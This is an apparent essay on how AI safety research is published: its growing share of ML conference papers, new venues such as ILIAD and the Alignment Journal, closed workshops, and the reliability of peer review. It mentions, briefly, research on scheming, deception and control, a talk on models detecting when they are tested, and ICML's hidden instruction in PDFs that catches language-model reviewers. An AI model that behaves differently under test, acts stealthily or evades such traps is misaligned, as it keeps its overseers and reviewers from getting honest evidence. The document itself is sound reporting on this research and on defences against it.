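Many of the 106 papers are clearly about safety, such as those on attacking the safeguards of language models, reporting AI incidents, and confirmation bias in people who supervise AI systems. Others, judging by their titles, are far from it, such as those on melanoma diagnosis, colour perception and Chinese essay writing. "Alignment" can be interpreted so broadly that it is hard to decide which papers belong, even in a track with specialist chairs and a formal test of relevance.

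### Safety's share of accepted papers

The best measure of how far safety research has entered the main ML conferences is *How much of ML research is about AI safety*. Its authors collected all 55,794 papers that ICLR and ICML accepted from 2019 to 2026 and NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read each title and abstract and put the paper into one of four classes:

- AI safety
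- truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI
- ethics and fairness
- general capabilities

It placed 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, in the safety class.

| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
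| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The 2026 row does not yet include NeurIPS papers. The three conferences have had similar shares of safety papers, so adding NeurIPS would probably raise the number of papers a good deal and the percentage much less.

Even without counting NeurIPS, the two conferences accepted about three times as many safety papers in 2026 as FAccT accepted papers in total. AI safety has grown this much without a dedicated conference of comparable standing, so a new field evidently doesn't need one to grow.

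The same model then gave each safety paper one of 17 topics.

| Topic | What researchers study | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | What happens inside a model | 657 |
| Alignment training | How to train models to behave as people intend | 457 |
| Adversarial robustness | Resistance to inputs designed to cause errors | 298 |
| Red-teaming | Attacks that expose a model's weaknesses | 286 |
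| Safeguards | Ways to block harmful requests and answers | 199 |
| Scalable oversight | Supervision of work that people can't easily check | 164 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Tests for abilities that could cause serious harm | 55 |
| Monitoring | Signs of trouble while a model is in use | 53 |
| Multi-agent safety | Risks when several AI systems interact | 45 |
| Scheming and deception | Models that mislead people or hide their aims | 34 |
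| Agent foundations | The theory of goal-directed systems | 27 |
| Policy and governance | Rules and institutions for AI | 26 |
| Control | Limits on the harm an untrustworthy model can do | 9 |
| Strategy and forecasting | Where AI is heading and how to respond | 8 |
| Model organisms | Models given a fault on purpose, for study | 5 |
| Biorisk | Help that AI could give to biological attacks | 3 |
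| AI welfare | Whether AI systems have interests that matter | 2 |

The four largest topics make up almost three quarters of the total. Adversarial robustness led from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Both fit the usual methods of machine learning well, because researchers can run experiments on existing models and report numerical results.

The table counts only accepted papers, so the small numbers at the bottom could mean that reviewers reject papers on those topics, that researchers publish them elsewhere, or that researchers have only just started working on them. Each paper is also counted under only one topic, so some research on control may appear under monitoring or oversight.

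### How far to trust the count

The researchers who did the count acknowledge its weaknesses. The line between safety and neighbouring fields such as explainable AI is unclear, and they adjusted their instructions to the language model until the classification seemed fair by their own criteria. They publish the model's reasoning for every paper so that others can check it. They also wanted to score each paper's relevance to existential risk, but found that language models judge this badly and that people sometimes disagree about it. The count leaves out workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, where much of the field's research appears.

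Another problem is that the classifier reads only titles and abstracts, and authors had a reason to mention safety in their abstracts once it became fashionable. Some of the growth may therefore come from new wording for research they would have done anyway. The AAAI track shows how broadly such labels can be applied. Relabelling seems unlikely to account for most of a 25-fold rise, but nobody has measured its share.

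Other definitions give much slower growth. *AI safety*, a page from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), counts English-language articles in all kinds of venues. It finds 11,829 with an American author between 2019 and 2024, with growth of 66% over the period, compared with 365% for Chinese authors. The three conferences accepted only 585 safety papers in those years, so ETO must be using a far broader definition. The two sources are compatible if safety research was already common elsewhere and reached the main ML conferences late.

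### Where the new authors came from

In a second analysis, *How much of ML research is about AI safety* searched the full texts for ties to safety organisations, training programmes and funders. It looked for names from its own list in each paper's front matter and acknowledgements, and a language model checked whether each match was a real affiliation or thanks rather than a passing mention.

About 600 of some 2,300 papers had such a tie. MATS, a fellowship programme for new safety researchers, led the most papers with 48, followed by the Montreal institute Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. Mila's figure is probably too high, because the model used a loose standard for deciding which non-corporate organisation had led a paper. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, and the next most common philanthropic funder appears in 10.

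In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a tie to one of these organisations. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with retrievable text did, or 16%. The study calls this decline slight, which seems too mild, although nine papers are too few for a good baseline. A better comparison is with all the years before 2026 combined, when the total figures imply that roughly a third of safety papers had a tie. The study estimates that it missed about 10% of affiliations, but correcting for this would raise the 2026 share by only one or two percentage points.

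Most of the growth has therefore come from people outside the organisations on the list. This is what supporters of integration hoped for, since the workshops were meant to get ordinary machine learning researchers interested in safety. But the growth would look the same if those researchers had become interested for reasons unrelated to the workshops.

### Whether the workshops caused the growth

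The number of safety papers more than tripled between 2023 and 2024, and their share rose from 1.5% to 4.2%. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in late 2022, and by 2024 researchers had mass-market chatbots to attack, repair and explain. Companies needed these chatbots to refuse harmful requests and resist manipulation, so red-teaming, safeguards and alignment training had commercial value whether or not anyone worried about existential risk.

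The ML Safety workshop, which offered $100,000 in prizes, took place within weeks of ChatGPT's release, so timing alone can't show which of them caused any later rise in safety's share. The earlier workshops are a better test. Safety researchers met at ICML and NIPS in 2016 and 2017, yet safety's share was still only 1.0% in 2022. This suggests that workshops alone bring a subject into the main programme very slowly, if at all.

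*A genealogy of AI safety* reports that AI governance work also expanded sharply after ChatGPT. Machine learning workshops are unlikely to explain that growth, because researchers publish little governance work at the main ML conferences, which accepted only 26 papers on policy and governance in eight years. The arrival of powerful chatbots is a likelier explanation for the growth of both governance and safety research. Commercial demand can also bring a technique from safety research into ordinary practice, as it did with training from human feedback.

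The workshops could still have had a less visible effect. When demand arrived, newcomers could start from existing lists of problems, a few datasets and some professors who knew the subject. One could test this by measuring what share of later safety papers came from the people who wrote the 29 papers from the 2016 NIPS workshop, their students and their co-authors. The smaller that share, the more likely it is that the field would have grown much the same without the workshops.

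## The case for partial separation through small meetings and a journal

Most safety papers at the main ML conferences report experiments on existing models. Theory is much scarcer, with only 27 accepted papers in eight years on agent foundations, the theory of goal-directed systems. Some researchers would therefore keep sending experimental papers to NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and add small venues of their own for research that those conferences serve badly.

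Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel (2025), in *Proceedings of ILIAD*, describe how the gap arose. Much early alignment research appeared on two online forums, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Far more now happens at ML conferences and inside companies, but that work leans heavily toward near-term concerns and questions that experiments can settle. They think this is partly justified, since stronger models make more useful experiments possible. But researchers still post much of the conceptual and long-term work on the forums or discuss it only in private.

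The two communities also have a low opinion of each other. Some academics think alignment researchers are sloppy, ignore earlier literature and reinvent known results. Some alignment researchers think academics are slow, too fond of credentials and unwilling to face the hard problems. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel think there is substantial truth in many of these complaints, and want a venue where each side would have to meet the other's standards.

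### A trial run at ILIAD

ILIAD is a series of conferences on the mathematical side of alignment. *Announcing ILIAD* offered free tickets and invited participants to propose and lead their own sessions. About 120 people came to the first meeting, in Berkeley in August and September 2024. The organisers then tried to publish reviewed proceedings, partly because game theory and cybernetics had each benefited from an early conference followed by a journal.

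The first issue contained nine papers and took more than eight months, which Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel call "silly". They asked each author to review two other submissions, assigned at random, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. They also found it hard to apply a consistent standard. Their main worry had been getting too few submissions, but they received enough and thought the overall quality was good.

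ILIAD's trouble with reviewers suggests that a specialist venue doesn't automatically provide expert reviews. Its reviewers were more specialised as a group than those at NeurIPS, but the organisers had no bidding system like the one NeurIPS uses, so they matched reviewers with papers more crudely and may have lost much of the advantage.

For the second meeting, ODYSSEY, in August 2025, the organisers aimed to finish reviews within two months and offered to pay reviewers. The proceedings were not archival, so authors could publish the same paper elsewhere before or afterwards. In reply to a reader's question about scope, Riedel said the organisers would probably consider any worthwhile topic that no other venue could review substantially better. They generally wanted to leave out subjects that existing journals handled well, including "almost all interpretability".

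### From proceedings to a journal

Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay then set out to start a permanent journal, the Alignment Journal, which they announced in early 2026. By September it had a senior editorial board of eight and had begun inviting selected authors to submit papers. The editors planned to open submissions to everyone in October.

The founders of the Alignment Journal have complaints about every existing option:

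- **ML conferences** overvalue short-term gains in what models can do, and their reviewers are rushed, weakly motivated and drawn from too narrow a pool. They often have no place for research that goes beyond conventional computer science.
- **Workshops** filter papers poorly, cost a lot to attend and give authors no formal publication.
- **Traditional journals** are slow, expensive and conservative, and their editors often don't know the alignment literature.
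- **Online forums** are extremely fast, but only the most popular posts get careful expert criticism, and universities don't reward people for providing it.

The founders offer no measurements to support these judgements. The small number of theory papers at the main ML conferences fits their complaint, but it could also mean that few people are writing such papers. The founders also complain about speed, but their own nine ILIAD papers took longer than a main ML conference usually needs.

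The founders chose a journal, although computer scientists generally prefer conferences. They want to publish each paper as soon as reviewers have finished, and an annual deadline would delay that. This matters less in a field with many conferences, because an author who misses one deadline can aim for the next, but alignment theory doesn't have many. Running a meeting would also take a lot of work unrelated to reviewing, and they could add one later. They also think artificial deadlines can make reviews sloppy, and would rather use payments to speed up reviewers and periodic award deadlines to speed up authors.

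Another reason is that the founders want more reviewers from neighbouring disciplines. A conference that receives all its papers at once can ask authors to review each other's work, as ILIAD did, but this would not bring in outside reviewers. The founders intend to list papers under review publicly and let any researcher volunteer to review one, with an editor deciding whether the volunteer is qualified. The journal SciPost Physics already does something similar.

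### What the journal turns away

The editors of the Alignment Journal look for claims whose significance "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". A paper showing that a certain attack works on five current chatbots would probably fail this test because its main finding is about those chatbots, while a proof that no safeguard of a certain kind can stop the attack would probably pass. The editors also want negative results, such as counterexamples to published guarantees and attempts at formalisation that failed for a reason the author can explain.

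A paper has to be correct and improve understanding of intelligent systems. It should also be the most valuable thing at least some alignment researchers could read now. It does not have to be strictly new, so a good synthesis of existing work can qualify.

The editors reject several common kinds of paper without sending them to reviewers:

- benchmarks and datasets
- tests of a model's abilities or tendencies with no theoretical or conceptual advance
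- attacks and defences that don't engage with theory
- reports of what researchers found inside a model, with no formal claim about what such findings can establish
- training techniques without a principled basis that authors judge mainly by performance
- position papers without a strong technical or conceptual contribution
- surveys without deep synthesis

This list rules out much of what safety researchers now publish. Interpretability, adversarial robustness, red-teaming, safeguards and dangerous-capability evaluations account for 64% of the safety papers at the main ML conferences since 2019. Some of those papers contain enough theory to qualify, but most do not. For now the editors are also unlikely to review work on governance, the effects of AI on society, or how people interact with AI systems.

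The Alignment Journal's narrow scope makes sense for a journal meant to fill a gap. It leaves the main ML conferences with the papers they already handle, and eight editors can't judge everything that people call alignment. But the name could lead readers to think the journal represents the whole field, when it mostly covers theory. The editors also welcome rigorous experiments on misalignment in the most advanced models, so they will have to decide how much theory such a paper needs.

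The journal is archival, which would normally force authors to choose between it and NeurIPS. But the editors follow the policy of the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, which accepts substantially expanded versions of conference papers, so authors can publish a result at NeurIPS and later send a longer paper to the journal. New theoretical results could be enough of an expansion, but adding proofs that didn't fit in the conference version would not.

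### Paying for reviews

The founders of the Alignment Journal consider expert attention the scarcest resource in publishing and propose to pay for it. They tried a simple payment scheme at ODYSSEY and have since suggested paying experts more at the journal.

| | ODYSSEY, 2025 | Proposal for the journal |
|---|---|---|
| Useful or standard review | $200 | $100 plus $20 a page |
| Excellent review | $400 | Twice the standard fee |
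| Early delivery | No bonus | $100 for each week before a four-week deadline |
| Writing the reviewer abstract | $100 | $300 |
| Average cost per paper | About $850 | About $3,000 |

Under the proposal, a standard review of a 20-page paper would earn $600 if it arrived a week early. An excellent review of the same paper would earn $1,500 if it arrived two weeks early and the reviewer also wrote the reviewer abstract. The founders consider these payments reasonable because they estimate that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce, including salaries.

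The $850 per accepted paper at ODYSSEY is an estimate based on two and a half reviews at an average of $300 each, plus $100 for the reviewer abstract. Rejected papers need no abstract but still cost about $750. If the editors accepted one paper in three, they would spend about $2,350 on reviewers per published paper. A small journal with generous donors can afford that. At the same rates, NeurIPS would have paid about $16 million to review its 21,575 submissions in 2025, so a main ML conference could not easily copy this reform.

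The effect of paying reviewers is not yet clear. ODYSSEY's reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slower to answer authors after the conference. The founders point out that the approaching conference may have hurried reviewers. When they described the trial, they had not yet paid anyone or asked reviewers for their views on the scheme, and they had no unpaid group for comparison.

The founders also expect some problems with paying reviewers. Reviewers may argue about whether their work was excellent, or suspect that editors pay more for favourable reports. Editors may be generous to friends. Some of the best-qualified people can't accept the money, including most staff at government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, and foreign students on some visas. The founders would let these reviewers direct the fee to a charity, though they admit this is a much weaker incentive.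 They are willing to change or drop the payments if they do harm.

### Abstracts written by reviewers

Reviewers may spend days on a paper, but readers usually learn only that the journal accepted it. Some conferences publish the full reviews. The founders of the Alignment Journal think publishing them makes the discussion less honest and more combative, and leaves readers with a long exchange in which people raise objections and later drop them.

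Each accepted paper will have two abstracts, one by the authors and one by a reviewer. The reviewer describes the paper's contents, strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work, and may sign the abstract or remain anonymous. ODYSSEY's organisers asked for reviewer abstracts of 150 to 500 words and told reviewers to describe a specific fault rather than call something weak.

The reviewers were franker than most authors would be about their own papers. Daniel Herrmann warned that the theorems in Abram Demski's paper on decision theory rely on strong assumptions and that readers hoping for new mathematics may find the proofs "anticlimactic". Rif Saurous wrote that Aryeh Brill's model of how general abilities appear in larger systems does not explain why they appear so suddenly. An anonymous reviewer called John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson's result about neural networks a useful but fairly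 straightforward extension of known results. The founders chose these examples to advertise the idea, so the other reviews may not be as good.

Authors don't have to agree with the reviewer's abstract, but they can withdraw the paper if nobody will change wording they can't accept. Editors may soften criticism to avoid losing a paper at that stage. The founders had worried about such conflicts at ODYSSEY but report very few.

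Reviewer abstracts could be especially useful to a new journal. A hiring committee that has never heard of the journal can at least read what an independent expert thought of the candidate's paper. That tells the committee more than an acceptance rate does, if its members read it.

### The conferences that already exist

AI safety also has some dedicated conferences, although none has the standing of FAccT or the security symposium. The most visible is run by the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). The conference first met at the OECD's Paris headquarters on 6 and 7 February 2025, just before a government summit on AI. Attendance was free but required an invitation, according to Civic Tech Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*, and people applied with either a statement of interest or a proposal for a talk or poster.

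The organisers wanted to influence governments as well as share research. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, sent a representative, and its *IASEAI '25* (2025) reports that the meeting ended with a ten-point call to action. Researchers who want a respected publication may see this as a drawback, because sceptics can dismiss the proceedings as advocacy.

One attendee complained online that the organisers had left networking to chance, although meeting the right people provides most of the value of such an event. He wanted an app for participants to look each other up and book meetings. He had also heard that only a couple of the roughly 650 participants had any government affiliation. Someone familiar with the plans replied that the organisers were seriously considering an app for 2026, and that they had secured funding only in late 2024, too late to book senior officials.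 Another reader doubted that every such event needs policymakers.

The second conference ran from 24 to 26 February 2026, again in Paris. Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm* (2026) reports that more than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended. *IASEAI‘2026 Conference* (2026), an account by the German research institute DFKI, lists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the best-known researchers in AI, among the speakers. The institute's staff ran a workshop there with colleagues from Freiburg and Oxford on how people can oversee AI systems effectively. It covered both European regulation and technology.

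The proceedings that IASEAI (2026) published through the AAAI in July contain 58 items on widely varying subjects. One paper tests whether advanced models can act stealthily, another proposes an international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, and others examine AI companies' environmental policies and foot complications in diabetic patients. The Alignment Journal would probably reject most of these, so the two venues complement each other more than they compete.

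Since 2023, the IEEE has run the Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML) for research on attacks and defences. Computer scientists already knew the IEEE's name when SaTML began, as it had also backed the security symposium. Researchers who want a meeting devoted to safety can also attend the Technical AI Safety Conference, which first met in Tokyo in 2024.

These conferences weaken the claim that safety researchers have nowhere else to publish. But each covers a different part of the field, and a student who publishes at one can't assume that people at the others will notice the work.

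### Closed meetings beside open conferences

FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, runs workshops that bring people together without publishing papers. Its *San Diego Alignment Workshop* (2025) took place on 1 and 2 December, immediately before NeurIPS opened in the same city. Earlier workshops took place in New Orleans, Vienna and Singapore, all of which have hosted a main ML conference. Researchers can attend both events on one trip, and the organisers don't need NeurIPS's approval for the programme.

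The San Diego workshop had more than 30 talks, including some by staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Marius Hobbhahn spoke about models that detect when someone is testing them, and Samuel Bowman of Anthropic discussed lessons from a first attempt at a "misalignment safety case", a structured argument that a system is safe even though it might have the wrong aims. Company researchers may discuss such work at a workshop like this long before they are ready to publish it.

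The rules encourage participants to speak freely. At the *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), held on 6 July, everything at the venue and on the event's online platforms was off the record by default. A participant could explicitly agree to let someone report a conversation, and speakers in the main room could choose to put their remarks on the record. Journalists could attend and move around freely, but had to wear badges and could not record private discussions without everyone's consent. The organisers could remove anyone who broke the rules.

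This protects an employee who wants to say that a safety method is failing or that a published result looks wrong. It also lets people from competing companies, or from China and the United States, talk without having each sentence treated as a public position. The Seoul speakers included people from Tsinghua University, OpenAI and South Korea's AI safety institute.

The closed meetings that allow this candour disadvantage people who aren't invited. FAR.AI describes its series as a gathering of top researchers, practitioners and policy experts, which is unlikely to include a student with no reputation or contacts. Invitations also favour people the organisers already know, so newcomers and critics from outside those networks are the most likely to miss out. They can't cite what they didn't hear, and nobody can check a claim that stays off the record. A closed meeting can help experts decide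 what to work on next, but it can't replace an open conference as a way to enter the field or as a source of evidence for public argument.

### Attention, money and prestige

One objection to all these venues is that they divide the attention of a limited number of people. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, for example, is a senior editor of the Alignment Journal and also co-chairs the AAAI alignment track. The journal's founders complain that alignment research is scattered across too many places, but their journal adds another. It could still help if theorists sent it some of the work they would otherwise post on forums. It would do harm if authors divided the same papers among more venues, leaving each with fewer readers and tired reviewers.

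Small venues also give their founders and funders a lot of influence. The journal's senior editors choose and remove their colleagues, and decide policy by consensus until they adopt formal rules. Two of them, Vanessa Kosoy and Daniel Murfet, were announced speakers at the first ILIAD. This is natural in a small field, but an author whose approach the group dislikes will have few other places to send a theoretical paper. The founders gave the advisory board a role in hearing complaints against editors, which should help if its members are willing to challenge people they know.

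Nearly all the journal's support comes from philanthropy. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund paid for the first year, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave additional money, and NTT Research, a company laboratory, provided in-kind help. The journal would presumably exceed FAccT's 20% limit for sponsors, though FAccT had no such limit for its first five years. The journal has avoided money from the companies that build the leading AI systems, which would be the most awkward source, but its editors still depend on funders with views about which safety research matters. The editors expect the journal to become an independent nonprofit eventually.

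Low prestige is harder to fix with rules. The Alignment Journal's founders acknowledge that authors may not want to commit an archival paper to a new journal. They have recruited well-known advisers, including Paul Christiano, who originated training from human feedback, and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026. But advisers don't normally handle papers, so a hiring committee can learn little about a particular article from their names.

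The journal's planned acceptance bar is modest, which adds to the difficulty because it gives up the prestige of a low acceptance rate. The founders would mark the best papers with awards instead. They concede that editors would then distribute most of the prestige through a "less transparent and less appealable process" than ordinary review. Mathematicians and philosophers, whose departments expect journal articles, may still find the journal attractive. A machine learning student who could get the same result into NeurIPS would usually be unwise to choose it.

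### Whether the field is large enough

AI safety is easily large enough for a general conference. ILIAD, a meeting on one branch of alignment, attracted more than twice as many people as the first security symposium, and IASEAI attracted over 800. ICLR and ICML accepted 999 safety papers in 2026, about three times FAccT's total, so a dedicated safety conference would match FAccT if it attracted a third of them. The language model used to identify these papers may have counted too many, but even half of them would be more than FAccT published.

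Finding reviewers would take more effort. If a safety conference accepted 300 papers at a rate of 25%, it would receive 1,200 submissions and need about 780 reviewers at FAccT's 2026 ratio of reviewers to submissions. The 999 papers must have at least that many authors between them, but many of these people are probably new to the subject and already review for the main ML conferences.

Theory may need a venue of its own. The first ILIAD proceedings contained a third as many papers as the main ML conferences had accepted on agent foundations in eight years. This suggests that theorists write more than those conferences publish, although the ILIAD papers were workshop papers and some might not have passed a stricter review. A conference with nine papers a year would be very small compared with NeurIPS, but a journal could publish them as they became ready and would need only enough reviewers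 for the next one.

Size therefore supports the founders' choice of a journal for theory, but it doesn't explain why safety has no large conference of its own. The likelier reason is that hundreds of authors would have to give up a well-known conference name on their CVs at about the same time, and each would do better to wait for the others to move first. Small venues can avoid this problem by taking papers whose authors have less to lose, such as long theoretical arguments or policy proposals that NeurIPS would probably reject. But this also limits their growth, because the strongest experimental papers will keep going to the main ML conferences.

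## Do specialists or the wider field review new work better?

If a researcher proves that a certain way of supervising AI systems must sometimes fail, a specialist reviewer will probably know whether the result is new and whether the proof's assumptions ever hold in practice. A reviewer from another part of machine learning may know neither, and may ask for an experiment that the proof doesn't need. But the outsider is more likely than the specialist to question something the whole subfield takes for granted, such as the idea that advanced systems will pursue stable goals.

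People who want dedicated conferences worry mostly that general reviewers don't understand the work, while those who prefer the main ML conferences worry mostly that specialists agree with it too easily. The best experiments on conference reviewing compare one general committee with another, so there is much better evidence about the faults of general reviewing than about those of specialist reviewing.

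### The chance of getting a specialist

Even at a general conference, a new field's specialists review some of its papers. How many they review depends on the size of the field and on how organisers assign reviewers. For example, if organisers drew four reviewers for each paper at random, and specialists made up a share *p* of the pool, a paper would get at least one specialist with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)⁴.

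AI safety made up 0.3% of accepted papers at the main ML conferences in 2019 and 8.3% in 2026. If the same share of reviewers were safety specialists, and each paper got four reviewers chosen at random, a safety paper would have had about a 1% chance of getting at least one specialist in 2019 and about a 29% chance in 2026. Even in 2026, its chance of getting two or more would have been less than 4%, so a specialist would usually have been the only one among the four reviewers.

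In practice, organisers assign papers using reviewers' bids and software that compares each submission with what reviewers have published, rather than at random. Both methods make a specialist more likely than other reviewers to get the paper. The last column of the table assumes, again only as an illustration, that each specialist is ten times as likely.

| Specialists' share of the pool | At least one specialist, random draw | At least one specialist, with matching |
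|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 1% | 11% |
| 4.2% | 16% | 77% |
| 8.3% | 29% | 92% |

Matching therefore helps a medium-sized field a lot and a tiny one only a little, unless the matching is much better than this. Perfect matching could give even a tiny field four specialists per paper, provided the field supplied reviewers in proportion to its submissions. In 2026, ICLR received 76,139 reviews from 18,054 people, or about four per reviewer, and its 19,525 submissions also got about four reviews each. At those rates, sixty specialists could review sixty papers among themselves, as long as the organisers found them.

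Qualified reviewers are hardest to find when a field is new. In their account of the 2025 conference, the NeurIPS programme chairs say that existing reviewers may not be qualified to handle new topics, and that even experienced ones may struggle while the expert communities are still emerging. When reviewers bid for the papers they want to review, they can also bid for a friend's. NeurIPS says that a small number of reviewers have bid deceptively in past years, so in 2025 the organisers relied less on bids and more on the matching software, which they think added errors of its own.

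For 2026, NeurIPS planned to give each area chair papers from a single subject where possible, and to have area chairs discuss standards for their own subcommunities before the submission deadline. This could help a new field more than an extra specialist reviewer would, because area chairs can overrule reviewers. But it only works if the organisers recognise the field as a subject and appoint an area chair from it.

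### When two committees review the same paper

In 2014 the NeurIPS programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent a tenth of submissions to two independent committees. Their successors repeated the experiment on a larger scale in 2021, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes how it worked.

The organisers picked 10% of papers at random and made two copies of each. They assigned each paper two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, then split these people at random between the copies. Different senior area chairs oversaw the two copies. The committees didn't know about the experiment. Authors found out just before they saw the reviews, and had to answer each set separately. The organisers accepted a paper if either committee recommended it, unless the other had found a fatal flaw.

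| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Papers with opposite decisions | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Opposite decisions expected by pure chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

In 2021 both committees accepted 99 papers and rejected 580, and the decision on the remaining 203 depended on which committee reviewed them. General reviewers therefore agreed fairly well on which papers to reject but much less on which to accept. About half of the accepted papers would have changed if the organisers had repeated the process.

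Some of these disagreements were over borderline papers. Area chairs had marked some of their decisions as ones that could go either way, and if those count as agreement, the rate of opposite decisions falls to 16.0%. The organisers later showed area chairs the other committee's discussion and asked for their view. In 48% of the answers received, area chairs called the paper a borderline case with no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee, and in only 7% did they think the other one had been right.

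In some cases, one committee found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work. A specialist seems especially likely to notice similar earlier work. On 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous.

Some authors put more effort into answering the reviewers who already liked their paper. In 50 cases, they replied only to the committee with the higher scores. Beygelzimer and colleagues warn that this may have skewed the experiment's results.

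Both committees also came from the same general pool, so the experiments show how much a decision depends on luck but not whether a committee of specialists would have chosen better papers. They do weaken the argument that acceptance at NeurIPS should impress a sceptic, who can reply that a different set of reviewers would have rejected half the programme.

### Reviewing more than twenty thousand papers

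NeurIPS was more than five times as large in 2021 as when Cortes and Lawrence ran their experiment, yet the two experiments gave similar results. The conference has more than doubled in size since 2021, which might have made decisions more random, but there is only an indirect estimate for later years. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) built a statistical model from 134,912 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2025 and used it to simulate pairs of committees.

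Huang's simulated committees disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers, with no reliable sign of an increase even though submissions grew about 24-fold. The study is a preprint by an independent researcher. Its model uses ICLR's public scores, which date from after reviewers have discussed a paper and moved closer together, so it treats some of that convergence as real agreement about quality. When Huang checked the model against the 2021 experiment, leaving out withdrawn papers, it predicted 21.9% disagreement with four reviewers, but the actual figure was 26.6%. Reviewing may therefore be noisier than the model suggests.

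Nor has each reviewer's share of the work grown much.

| NeurIPS | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 9,122 | 21,575 |
| Reviewers | over 8,000 | 20,518 |
| Area chairs | 708 | 1,663 |
| Submissions per area chair | 12.9 | 13.0 |

The organisers recruited people about as fast as papers arrived, but they worry about who those people are. The NeurIPS chairs took more area chairs from self-nominated volunteers, and more of them were new to the job. Su and Su say in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* that the pool of high-quality reviewers has grown much more slowly than submissions. As ICML integrity chairs, they are well placed to know, though they don't give a figure for reviewer quality.

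Pressure on authors makes the problem worse. Chen and colleagues estimate that university AI faculty each publish over 4.5 papers a year, twice as many as a decade ago. ICML received 24,661 submissions in 2026 and accepted 6,552 (26.6%). Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues report in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* that the organisers complain about authors who submit many small variations on one theme. The organisers now require the authors on each paper to nominate a qualified reviewer from among themselves, and anyone with four or more papers must help run the reviewing.

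People who are required to review may do it badly. At NeurIPS in 2025, some reviewers raised their scores just to end an argument with the authors, then stayed silent or criticised the paper in private discussion with the area chair. A specialist conference that requires its authors to review could have the same problem, but its reviewers would at least know the subject.

ICML also gets expert opinion from an unusual source, the authors themselves. Those with several submissions rank them, and area chairs look again at papers where the ranking differs sharply from the reviewers' scores. Authors know their own papers better than anyone, but they are not very reliable judges of them. In the survey that accompanied the 2021 experiment, co-authors disagreed about a third of the time over which of their joint papers was better.

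### Reviews that nobody wrote

Language models now write some of the reviews at the main ML conferences. According to Slashdot's *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI*, a summary of a report in *Nature*, researchers became suspicious when reviews of their ICLR 2026 submissions were oddly wordy and asked for non-standard statistics. One of them, Graham Neubig, offered a reward to anyone who could scan the whole conference for AI-written text.

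Pangram, a company that sells software for detecting AI text, took up the offer. It classified 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. Pangram has a commercial interest in finding many such reviews, but it also tested the software on reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT, and reports that none were misclassified as fully AI-generated. ICLR let reviewers use language models if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result, so not every flagged review broke the rules.

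ICLR responded by using detection software only to find suspicious cases, which area chairs then checked. Reviewers who had posted false claims or invented references could have their own papers rejected.

ICML let reviewers choose between a policy that banned language models and one that allowed limited help. To catch violations, it hid an instruction in the PDF of every submission telling language models to put two particular phrases into the review. Human readers wouldn't notice the instruction, but a language model would usually follow it. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that this caught 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI. ICML deleted those reviews and rejected 497 papers whose designated reviewers were among the violators.

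These 795 reviews are about 1% of all reviews at ICML. That share isn't directly comparable with ICLR's 21%, because ICML counted only reviews by people who had promised not to use AI. Agarwal and colleagues also admit that the trap was easy to avoid and may have caught only the most careless reviewers, such as those who pasted in the model's answer unchanged.

Machine-written reviews weaken the main argument for generalist reviewers, which is their independence. An author who gets four reviews may now get one that represents no person's judgement. Specialists can also cheat this way, but nobody has published a similar count for the security symposium or FAccT that would allow a comparison.

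A good AI review might be better than a rushed human one. For its 2026 meeting, AAAI had an AI system review all 22,977 papers that reached full review, in less than a day. The system's developers report that authors and committee members preferred its reviews to human ones for technical accuracy and research suggestions. NeurIPS is running a more careful test this year, randomly assigning reviewers to work alone, with an AI assistant, or with an assistant and structured guidance. If such tools become good at finding earlier work and checking proofs, a new field will need specialists less for those tasks, but it will still need people to judge whether the problem is worth solving.

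### How the security symposium tightened its reviewing

The security symposium's specialist committee changed as the field grew. Neumann and colleagues say that people who submitted papers complained of an occasional lack of impartiality. The organisers responded by introducing blind reviewing, which hides the authors' names from reviewers. At about the same time, the mostly academic programme began to include more practical papers, and the standard for acceptance gradually rose.

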